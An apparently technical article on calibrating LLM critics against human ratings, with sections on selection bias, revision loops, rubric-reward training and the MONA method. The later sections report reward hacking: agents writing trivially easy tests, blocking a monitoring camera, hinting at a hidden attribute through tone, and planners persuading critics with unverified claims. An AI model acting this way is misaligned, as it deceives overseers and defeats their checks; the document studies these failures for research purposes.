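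| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority of the 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Majority, after repairing badly formatted verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Four objections are enough to reject, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression fitted to five human-labelled sets | 1.2 points |

The 17.6-point error was an underestimate of how much of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, even though the paper is about agreeable judges. People found 92.8% of the feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Formatting also explains most of the majority vote's 14.8-point error. Almost 10% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule in effect counted these against the feedback. Repairing the format reduced the error by ten points.

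The veto works because objections are rare and therefore informative. Rejecting feedback when four of the 14 judges object caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority vote, and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto therefore reduces over-endorsement, but it usually also rejects more valid feedback. The number four came from the human labels, so a developer with a different task or panel would need labelled examples to choose a new one.

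The veto is poor at catching invalid feedback, even though its error in the overall share is only 2.8 points. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 invalid ones, it would accept about 52 of the 75 and refuse about 42 of the 925 valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel in the total, which is fine for a benchmark. That doesn't help someone deciding whether to carry out a particular plan, because the panel would accept 69% of bad work.

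Requiring fewer objections for a rejection would catch more of the invalid feedback, but at most about 74% of it, because all 14 judges missed the rest. If a single objection were enough, the panel would also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, although missing verdicts account for part of that figure. Rejecting that many good plans may be acceptable when a plan could do serious damage and a person then reviews the rejected ones, but it isn't acceptable for ordinary holiday plans.

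The regression corrects the estimated share after the judges have voted. It uses the same equation as Collot and colleagues to link the share of work a judge approves to the share that is valid, and it assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer. The 14 judges and 14 writers give 196 approval rates, from which the method estimates 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for every writer, and a true positive and a true negative rate for every judge. It fits values that reproduce the approval rates and stay close to the human labels, with most weight on the true negative rates. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient judges and good feedback produce the same approval rates. One labelled set reduced it to about the level of the best panel, and five reduced it to 1.2 points.

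That last figure looks better than it is, because five of the six labelled sets were used for fitting and only one remained for testing. The largest error over one model will usually be smaller than the largest over six. The six models were also very similar. Four of them had between 92.8% and 93.5% valid feedback, so guessing that each model matches the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points without any judge. The regression improves on that guess by only about one point, and labelling the five additional sets took an estimated 200 hours. The regression also leaves each verdict unchanged, so a bad plan that the panel has accepted stays accepted.

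## Correcting scores with human labels

A developer can correct a critic's scores without changing the critic, using a sample of plans that people have also rated. The right method depends on what the scores are for. Someone deciding whether to carry out a plan needs a more accurate score for that plan, while someone reporting how often a planner writes acceptable plans needs only a correct average, so errors on individual plans do no harm if they cancel out.

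Both uses require human ratings, because comparing critics with each other can't reveal an error they share. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score coding agents' work on 55 tasks in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Their correction, which uses no human labels, calculates the expected score from each model in each language using the model's and the language's overall averages, then removes any departure from it. On a separate set of preference questions, it raised the judges' agreement with people from 68.7% to 76.6%. But as Mahmood and colleagues point out, if every model scored Swahili five points too low, the correction would leave that error in place. The two critics in the physics study shared this kind of error, as both over-rated the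 AI-written plans by nearly a point.

### A better score for each plan

Suppose a critic scores 200 plans from 1 to 5 and reviewers rate the same plans. The last three columns show what each score would become under three common corrections.

| Critic's score | Plans | Reviewers' average | Constant shift | Straight line | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.23 | 1.84 | 1.80 |
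| 2 | 20 | 2.6 | 1.23 | 2.26 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.4 | 2.23 | 2.69 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 80 | 3.1 | 3.23 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 60 | 3.6 | 4.23 | 3.54 | 3.60 |

The constant shift subtracts the mean signed error, here 0.77. This corrects the average, but it moves a score of 1 below the bottom of the scale and still over-rates the plans that got a 5. The straight line, 1.41 + 0.425 × score, also corrects the spread. Its slope is well below 1 partly because the critic's scores contain random error, so plans with extreme scores tend to be closer to average than their scores indicate.

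Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting map from critic scores to human scores that never decreases as the critic's score rises. Where the reviewers' average falls, as it does between critic scores of 2 and 3, the method merges the two levels and assigns both the average across all their plans. It can follow any rising curve, but it needs more labels than fitting a line does, because each level's corrected value depends mostly on the plans at that level. For example, the corrected value for a score of 1 comes from only ten plans.

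With a threshold of 4, isotonic regression and the straight line would reject every plan, even though reviewers must have given some of the plans in the bottom row a 4 or 5. An average rating is the wrong target for a yes/no decision. The developer should instead calculate what share of plans the reviewers accept at each critic score, and choose a threshold for that share based on which error does more harm.

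None of these corrections can repair a wrong ranking. If the critic gives plan P a 5 and plan Q a 4, any non-decreasing map will score P at least as high as Q, even if the reviewers much prefer Q. In the physics study, the critics ranked ChatGPT's plans first on average, and the reviewers ranked them last. Lowering all the high scores would lower those of ChatGPT's plans, but also those of any DeepSeek plans with the same scores. These corrections therefore help with thresholds and reports, but not with choosing the best of several plans.

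### Using features of the text

To change the ranking, a correction needs information besides the score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, provide a way to add it, called Bridge. Their model assumes that people rate a piece of work according to a hidden quality H. The critic's ratings come from a hidden score C, which depends on the same quality and on features X of the text, such as its length:

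C = βH + γX

The chance that a person gives a rating of at least k is σ(H − αₖ), where αₖ is the cut-off for that rating and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the probability the critic gives to each possible rating, either from its token probabilities or by asking it many times (50 in these experiments).
2. Convert those probabilities into C.
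3. Use the human ratings to estimate β, γ and the cut-offs, with H = (C − γX)/β.

For a yes/no critic, C is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the critic gives an AI-written plan an 80% chance of being acceptable, so C = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the fit gives β = 2 and a cut-off of 0.5, with no features, the corrected chance is about 55%. Suppose the model then includes a feature that is 1 for AI-written plans and 0 for others, with a fitted γ of 1. The AI-written plan's corrected chance falls to 42%. A human-written plan that the critic rated at 70% gets 48%, so it now ranks above the AI-written plan.

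Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two sets of human ratings. BigGen Bench has 2,780 responses to a range of tasks, including some planning, each rated on five levels. Chatbot Arena records users' choices between two chatbot answers, and they used 5,000 of these. They fitted Bridge without text features, using 20 to 320 human labels. On average across the judges, Bridge beat the raw judgements on accuracy, calibration and fit to the human ratings. It also matched or beat ordinary logistic regression, with the clearest advantage on BigGen Bench. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, putting up to 80 labelled examples in the judge's prompt helped only slightly.

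Adding features brought smaller gains than the basic fit did, so the basic fit is the sensible place to start for a developer with a few hundred rated plans. For yes/no verdicts, however, it can't change the ranking if β is positive.

According to the fitted model, judges on Chatbot Arena favoured bold text more than people did, and creativity less. On both datasets, judges also appeared to favour shorter answers than people did, which conflicts with the common finding that judges prefer long ones. Random error may explain the conflict. The model treats C as an exact function of quality and features. If a judge also makes random errors, and longer answers tend to be better, length will help to predict the human ratings even when the judge has no preference about length. The fit will then show a bias against long answers. The estimated effect on Chatbot Arena was much larger for GPT-4.1 nano,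 a small and probably noisier judge, than for GPT-4.1 (−2.05 against −0.54), which is consistent with this explanation. The length term can improve the corrected scores whether or not the bias is real, but it is weak evidence about the cause of the errors.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* framework uses a related model, mainly to measure bias. It treats each score as depending on who gave it and on what was scored, including the item's length and which model wrote it. It is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. For the physics plans, such a model would have one term for critics, one for AI authorship and one for the combination of the two. The combined term would be about 0.92 points, the difference between the critics' average errors on AI-written and human-written plans. The model's advantage over comparing averages is that the range around the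 0.92 could account for the small number of plans and reviewers.

### Calibration within groups

A critic's scores can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group of plans. Suppose a critic compares many pairs of answers and each time gives a 70% chance that people will prefer the first. People prefer the first answer 55% of the time when it is longer and 85% of the time when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, 70% is correct on average, but it is 15 percentage points too high when the first answer is longer and 15 points too low when it is shorter.

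*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CallM, a method that corrects for such groups. It requires multicalibration: within every group, and within every band of stated confidence, the average confidence must be close to the share of cases where people agree with the judge. The groups can overlap, so an answer might be both long and from the judge's own model family. An algorithm searches the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ to find groups where the judge is systematically wrong. A developer can also name groups directly.

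The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge, and five sets of human preferences between pairs of answers. Without named groups, CallM reduced the calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best alternative for each reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. One of the alternatives, CalibraEval, learns an order-preserving map of the kind described above. Naming the groups reduced CallM's remaining calibration error for length by about a third on average.

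CallM also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. It can do this because its correction depends on the answers as well as the confidence, so it can reverse some choices while keeping others that had the same confidence. The paper proves that accuracy must rise if the reversed choices have large enough margins to outweigh the remaining calibration error.

Such a detailed correction needs a lot of labels. The largest dataset had about 74,000 comparisons, and each test used around 80% of the data to learn the correction. Another method did better in three cases, all from the two smallest datasets, which had 3,000 and 709 comparisons. A developer with 200 rated plans could reasonably check two or three named groups, such as AI-written plans and long plans, but could not search for unknown ones. CallM has been tried only on choices between two answers, and the paper leaves scores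 for single answers to future work.

### A correct average over many plans

To estimate the share of acceptable plans, there is no need to know which verdicts are wrong. The equation from Collot and colleagues links the share y that a critic endorses to the true share x. With the false positive rate written as 1 − TNR, where TNR is the true negative rate, it becomes y = (TPR + TNR − 1) · x + 1 − TNR, and therefore

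x = (y + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. In the example of 200 plans, Critic A had a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.60, and it endorsed 60% of the plans. The formula gives (0.60 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50, or 40%, which is the correct share.

Suppose Critic A then endorses 50% of a new batch and its error rates haven't changed. The formula gives (0.50 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50, or 20%. Other corrections based on the same 200 labels give different answers:

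| Method | Estimated share of acceptable plans |
|---|---|
| Use the endorsement rate as it is | 50% |
| Average the corrected scores of single plans | 35% |
| Subtract the old 20-point gap | 30% |
| Use the formula | 20% |

Subtracting the old gap fails because the gap depends on the mix of good and bad plans. The new batch has more bad plans, so Critic A wrongly accepts more of them, and the gap grows to 30 points.

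The 35% comes from giving each endorsed plan a 60% chance of being acceptable and each refused plan a 10% chance. Those figures were right for the old plans but are too high for the new batch. The developer can use the true share of 20% to improve the single-plan scores too. The chance becomes 0.20 × 0.90/0.50, or 36%, for an endorsed plan and 4% for a refused plan.

### How few labels blur the estimate

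In practice, the developer only has estimates of the two error rates. Let n be the number of new plans, m₁ the number of labelled plans that people accepted, m₀ the number they rejected, and J = TPR + TNR − 1. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

variance = [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + x² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

More critic verdicts shrink only the part of the error that contains n. Even with an enormous new batch, Critic A's 80 good and 120 bad labelled plans leave a 95% interval of about 6% to 34% around the estimate of 20%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the true negative rate, since most of the new plans are bad. A developer who can influence which plans people label can therefore narrow the interval by including more bad ones, but only modestly. The best split of 200 labels for Critic A would give an interval of about 7%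 to 33%.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1, but the example is unusually favourable. The critic endorses 30% of the work and wrongly accepts 30% of bad work, so the corrected share of good work is zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the same critic endorsed 50% of the work, 200 labels would give an interval about 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take nearly 900.

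Labelling the new plans directly can work better. If reviewers judged 200 randomly chosen plans from the new batch and the developer ignored the critic, the interval would be about 14% to 26%, less than half as wide. For a critic that is equally accurate on good and bad plans, using labels to measure its error rates can work better than labelling the new plans only if that accuracy is above about 85% and the share of acceptable plans isn't close to 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy, for example, the share has to be between 17% and 83%.

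Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against users' choices on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The comparison assumes that the developer pays for every label. Old labels cost nothing to reuse, so the formula is still worthwhile if the same critic judges many batches and its error rates stay the same.

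### Combining fresh labels with the critic

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with the critic's judgments. People label a random sample of the new batch, and the critic judges all of it. The simplest version takes the critic's average for the whole batch and adds the average difference (human minus critic) in the sample. This is like subtracting the gap, except that the gap is measured on the current batch. The method works for both scores and yes/no verdicts.

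A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the critic gets:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ · (critic's average in the batch − critic's average in the sample)

Suppose people accept 20% of the plans in the sample, and the critic endorses 54% of the sample but only 50% of the whole batch. The sample probably contains slightly too many good-looking plans, so the estimate should go down a little. The estimate stays at 20% with λ = 0 and falls to 16% with λ = 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a nearly useless critic gets almost no weight.

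The formula also shows what share of the labels a critic can save. With unlimited critic verdicts and the best value of λ, the variance is (1 − r²) times the variance with labels alone, where r is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the reviewers'. For Critic A, r is 0.50 on the original plans, which saves 25% of the labels, and 0.40 on the new batch, which saves 16%. The next table assumes that half the plans are acceptable and that the critic is equally accurate on good and bad plans.

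| Critic's accuracy | Labels needed for the precision of 200 labels alone |
|---|---|
| 75% | 150 |
| 85% | 102 |
| 90% | 72 |
| 95% | 38 |

A critic has to be right about 85% of the time to halve the number of human labels needed. The Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues, which judges completed computer tasks, would have saved roughly a third of the labels on their outside set, based on its error rates there. A critic that can only read a plan will probably save fewer.

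### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the share of good work differs between the labelled batch and the batch being scored. In their simulations, prediction-powered inference (PPI) became biased under that condition. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula becomes unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between the models whose work it judges, while PPI++ remains reliable because it uses separate labels for each model.

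Suppose a developer measures Critic A's error rates on one planner's work and uses them for a second planner, whose bad plans are more convincing:

| | Planner 1 | Planner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of acceptable plans | 40% | 30% |
| Bad plans that the critic accepts | 40% | 60% |
| Plans that the critic endorses | 60% | 69% |
| Corrected share, using Planner 1's error rates | 40% | 58% |

Planner 2 is 10 points worse, but its raw endorsement rate is 9 points higher. The correction divides that false lead by J, which is 0.50 here, and so doubles it to 18 points. A J of 0.10 would multiply the 9-point lead by ten.

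Fiedler found large differences in J when two judges marked two models' answers to exam questions:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. Mistral Large may have been no better than chance at judging Gemma 3's biology answers, since the interval for its J runs from −0.06 to 0.25. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

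Both papers' criticisms are correct, so the choice between methods depends on which assumption is more likely to fail. For plans, constant error rates seem the riskier assumption, because the critics' errors in both the physics study and the Blocksworld tests depended heavily on where the plans came from. A developer comparing planners should therefore label some plans from each planner and use PPI++.

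A correction might have to change between kinds of work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 completed customer-service conversations, about half from retail and half from telecoms. They suggest a separate linear correction for each measure. They consider this well supported in retail but not in telecoms, because in retail the models' average scores on ten measures correlated strongly with people's.

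| Setting | Judge | Correlation, all ten measures | Without the count of recovery turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Telecoms | GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Telecoms | GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The last column, recalculated from the published averages, leaves out the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error. This count can exceed 2, while almost all the other averages lie between 0 and 1, so it has a large effect on the correlation. Without it, retail still looks better than telecoms, but the difference is much smaller.

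The correlations are also weak evidence for the proposed correction, which Singh and colleagues did not fit or test. The correlations show that measures with high human averages tend to have high judge averages. Fitting a line to correct one measure, such as safety, would work only if the judge's safety scores rose with people's from one conversation to the next, but the study compared only averages.

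The averages do show that a correction from one setting can fail badly in the other. One measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that an agent took only after the customer confirmed them. In retail, people put this share at 0.69 and the GPT-4.1 judge put it at 0.51, so multiplying the judge's score by 1.36 would correct it. In telecoms, the same correction would raise the judge's score only from 0.20 to 0.27, while people gave 0.99. A higher score means a safer agent, so the judge was far too harsh in telecoms, although the paper describes people as stricter.

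### When to label again

If the critic's model or prompt changes, the existing human ratings are still valid. The developer can run the new critic on the plans that people have already rated and recalculate the correction. This is worth doing even for a minor upgrade, which can shift scores a lot, as it did with the Brazilian essays.

After a change in planner or type of plan, only new human ratings can show whether the old correction still works, because the critic's endorsement rate can change for different reasons. When Critic A's rate fell from 60% to 50%, the formula estimated that 20% of plans were acceptable. But the rate would also have fallen to 50% if 40% of plans were still acceptable and the bad ones had become easier to recognise, so that the critic wrongly accepted 23% of them instead of 40%.

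A modest sample is often enough to detect a large change. If people rate 100 new plans and reject 60, the developer has about a 73% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 60%. A smaller rise would usually go unnoticed, so finding no significant change doesn't prove that the old error rates still apply. Fiedler makes the same point about differences in J between models.

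A correction can also become outdated when the reviewers change. In one version of the retail test in the voice-agent study, three annotators put the agents' success after a speech-recognition error at 0.20, 0.26 and 0.65. A correction fitted to the third annotator would produce much higher scores than one fitted to the first. Before switching reviewers, a developer can have the new ones rate some of the old plans and check whether their ratings match the earlier ones.

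For a critic in regular use, having people rate a few randomly chosen plans every week, including refused ones, is probably easier than waiting for a known change. The recent ratings can provide the labels for PPI++ and show whether the error rates are drifting.

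## Choosing and training on the critic's scores

Even after a developer has corrected a critic's scores on ordinary plans, the scores can be too high for the plans it picks. This happens because using the scores to choose a plan, decide when to stop revising or set rewards in training favours plans that the critic over-rates.

### The best of ten

Suppose a planner writes ten equally good plans, and a critic scores each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error, so its score is about 1.54 points too high on average, even though the critic doesn't over-rate the plans as a group. This average over-rating grows with the number of candidates, from 0.85 points with three equally good plans to about 2 points with thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people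 who take uncertain estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased.

The effect is smaller when the plans really differ. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of ten is on average 2.18 points above the mean. Half of the variance in the scores is real, so the winner is typically 1.09 points better than the average plan and over-rated by another 1.09. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula, which for independent errors is

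average over-rating of the winner = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal values as there are plans to choose from (1.54 for ten).

The over-rating shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler originally reported. In an example with three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart, their 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

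Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with prior knowledge about such plans, using Bayes' rule. In the example with ten varied plans, this means halving each score's distance from the mean. If the mean is 6 and the winner scored 8.18, its adjusted score is 7.09, which is right on average. The same plan still wins, because every score moves toward the mean in the same proportion. The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a plan with an almost error-free score of 7.5 would beat the plan whose 8.18 was adjusted to 7.09. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about this remedy, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. For a plan critic, a sample of human ratings can supply one.

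If a critic is calibrated at every score, its scores already include this adjustment. If the plans it scores 7 deserve a 7 on average, then the highest-scoring of ten plans drawn independently from the same population also deserves its score on average. But ten plans for one request are not independent draws from that population, because they share the request's difficulty.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well an LLM judge picks the best of several chatbot replies. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the variance in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Picking the reply that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over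 random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

These figures imply that a straight-line correction fitted to all the replies would predict about twice the real advantage of a high-scoring reply over competing replies. The correction would be accurate for ordinary replies but not for the comparison that decides which one to use. A developer can avoid this error by fitting the correction to differences between plans for the same request.

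Coarse scores were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two replies to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg instead asked GPT-5 which of two replies was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some very easy pairs inflated these results, and Landesberg warns that direct comparison doesn't always help as much with four candidates.

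More candidates also give the critic more chances to choose wrongly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents' completed runs were less accurate when picking the verified run out of a group with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed run at a time. Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable. A judge that prefers the good run to each of five rivals 90% of the time might pick it from the whole group as little as 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

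### Scoring the winner again

Hu and Tang measured the over-rating in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as maths problems. The loop kept a new version if it answered more test items correctly. The scoring errors came from the small number of items rather than from an LLM critic, but selection inflates the scores in the same way. With 16 items, the final versions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

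Having the same critic score the winning plan again removes luck that varies between calls, but not errors the critic repeats in every call, such as a preference for the plan's style. Human reviewers, or at least a critic from another vendor that took no part in the selection, should therefore score a sample of winning plans.

Over-rating can also occur when a critic judges a single plan against a threshold. Suppose a plan's true quality is 1 point below the threshold for endorsement, and the critic's error has a standard deviation of 1. The critic will endorse the plan about 16% of the time, and those endorsements will score it 1.53 points too high on average. Hu and Tang use the same calculation to show why keeping only the changes that appear to be improvements overstates their benefit when most changes do harm. In their runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first were real improvements.

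### Revising until the critic approves

A revision loop gives a critic repeated chances to endorse a bad plan. Suppose 20% of a planner's drafts are good, and Critic A endorses 90% of the good drafts and 40% of the bad ones. It then endorses half of all drafts, and 36% of those are good.

If the planner writes up to five independent drafts and stops at the first endorsement, the critic will endorse one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), but still only 36% of the endorsed plans will be acceptable. The table compares Critic A with the stricter Critic B, which endorses 70% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, and with a checker that makes no mistakes.

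| Critic | Ends with an acceptable endorsed plan | Ends with an unacceptable endorsed plan | Ends with no endorsed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| Critic B | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Perfect checker | 67% | 0% | 33% |

The loop with Critic A is better than using the first draft, which is acceptable only 20% of the time. But a developer who watched only the endorsement rate would see it rise from 50% to 97% and might think the planner had almost solved the task. The two critics have the same Youden's J, but Critic B does better on both kinds of plan because a wrongful refusal usually leads only to another draft.

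Real drafts are not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. In an extreme case, every draft is acceptable for 20% of requests and none is acceptable for the other 80%. As before, 20% of first drafts are acceptable and 36% of Critic A's first-round endorsements are correct. But after five rounds, it will have endorsed a bad plan for 92% of the hard requests (1 − 0.6⁵), and only 21% of all the plans it has endorsed will be acceptable. The later rounds consist almost entirely of hard requests, so each extra round adds more bad endorsements than good ones.

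The planner also revises in response to the critic's feedback. If the critic correctly flags that an itinerary has no hotel for the second night, the next draft is more likely to be acceptable than one written from scratch, so the independent calculation is too pessimistic. But the planner may fix only the faults the critic detects. If the itinerary relies on a last train that doesn't exist and the critic doesn't detect this, the planner can add the hotel, fix the budget and keep the train. The new draft still can't be carried out, but it has fewer faults that the critic can detect, so the critic's false positive rate rises from round to round.

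A planner can also change the verdict without improving the plan. After a complaint about tight connections, it might add a sentence claiming that it has checked every connection, and a critic with no timetable may accept the claim. A developer can't tell from the critic's approval whether revisions win it more by improving plans or by persuading the critic, since GPT-4 also approved most of the invalid final plans in the 2023 self-critique loop. To find out, the developer can have people read some of the approved plans from each round and calculate the share that are acceptable for each round.

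### Training a planner on rubric scores

A critic that chooses among ten plans can over-rate only the kinds of plans that the planner already writes. Training the planner on the critic's scores can make it write over-rated plans more often, and eventually write plans unlike any that people rated to calibrate the critic. The calibration may then no longer apply.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans using a critic's scores as the reward. Other models extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. The planner, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans using the requirements and a reference solution.

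For each requirement, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and avoiding unnecessary cost, and listed any violations. A requirement counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty if the plan was longer than 750 words or had the wrong format. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. They also told the grader to list weaknesses before grading because models of this size were often too lenient.

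Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. On average, they rated the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10 and the original model's 7.31.

| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
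| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that training on a critic's scores can produce plans that experts prefer, but the improvement was uneven. The experts were split almost evenly on clarity, but they clearly found the trained model's plans less feasible. Nobody carried out the plans, so "likely research outcome" is the experts' forecast. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI-written ideas did much worse after execution than reviewers had expected.

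Scores recorded during training suggest why feasibility suffered. The grader's scores kept rising throughout, including on cost and effort, but Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as a separate critic, rated the plans progressively worse on those two criteria. From about step 120, its overall scores also began to diverge from the grader's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the grader to overrate them. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100 for their main results.

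The experts saw only that earlier version, so the later divergence is between two critics, not between a critic and people. But the experts agreed with Claude on feasibility, so the grader was likely rewarding complexity that people did not want, probably even before the overall scores diverged.

A second critic is still an imperfect check. A panel of three stronger models, including Claude, agreed only weakly with the experts' majority preferences (a kappa of 0.297). Goel and colleagues also used Claude's scores to choose training settings. For example, they removed the KL penalty, which keeps a trained model close to its original behaviour, after a smaller planner met 29.7% of requirements without it and 23.3% with it. They noticed no exploitation of the grader when they looked through the plans, but the choice still depended on a critic. The expert comparison is more convincing because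 they ran it only once, after finishing the model.

*SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a plan critic both to filter plans and to train the planner. A single model invented maths and coding problems, planned solutions, solved the problems and scored the plans. A plan reached the solver only if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was at least 0.3. Half of the planner's reward came from this score and half from correct formatting. A program checked the final answers, but their correctness did not affect the planner's own reward.

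With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on validation problems rose to 69.5% between steps 100 and 140, then fell to 61.6% by step 240, even though a program checked the answers. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had specialised too much in the problems it had invented. A planner learning to get high scores from the critic rather than make better plans could cause a similar decline, and the accuracy curve isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

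### Rewarding each step for its prospects

The research planner received one reward for a whole plan. An agent that acts in several steps can also exploit its reward by using an early step to make a later one look better. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method to prevent this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of present and expected future rewards. MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

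immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a program or a language model, and must judge the step without using its actual consequences. Later rewards don't affect the training of that step, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off only later.

In one of the experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rewarded the test cases for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its code passed them and earned high rewards, but did badly on better tests that the agent had not written. With MONA and the same reward information, the agent earned less reward but wrote better code.

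Approval errors matter more under MONA because later results can't correct them. Suppose an agent can book a flexible ticket, which leads to a successful trip 80% of the time, or a non-refundable one, which does so 50% of the time. The overseer estimates 60% for the flexible ticket and 70% for the non-refundable one. With enough experience, an agent trained on the results would learn to book the flexible ticket, but under MONA it would keep learning to book the non-refundable one. Over-endorsement therefore teaches bad steps, and under-endorsement prevents the agent from learning good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept the second problem in exchange for safety. Their example is a famous AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to top Go players and would be hard to learn under MONA.

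Approval can be useful even when it is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this happen, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn the reward twice. With more noise, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, which made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without cheating. Random noise is a fairly mild test, because a critic that consistently prefers the wrong kind of step would mislead the agent in the same direction every time.

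Using the results of the agent's own actions to correct the overseer's errors can bring back the cheating that MONA is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in a loan task, where the agent had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a fixed model then decided on the loan. When the overseer's approval depended on how good that decision turned out to be, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. Human ratings of a step's prospects avoid this problem as long as the raters haven't seen the outcome.

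MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step. Writing a whole plan is a single step, so MONA would not have stopped the research planner from adding detail that impressed its grader. MONA is more relevant to agents that alternate between planning and acting, especially when an early action can influence a later evaluation.

### A small test of learned approval

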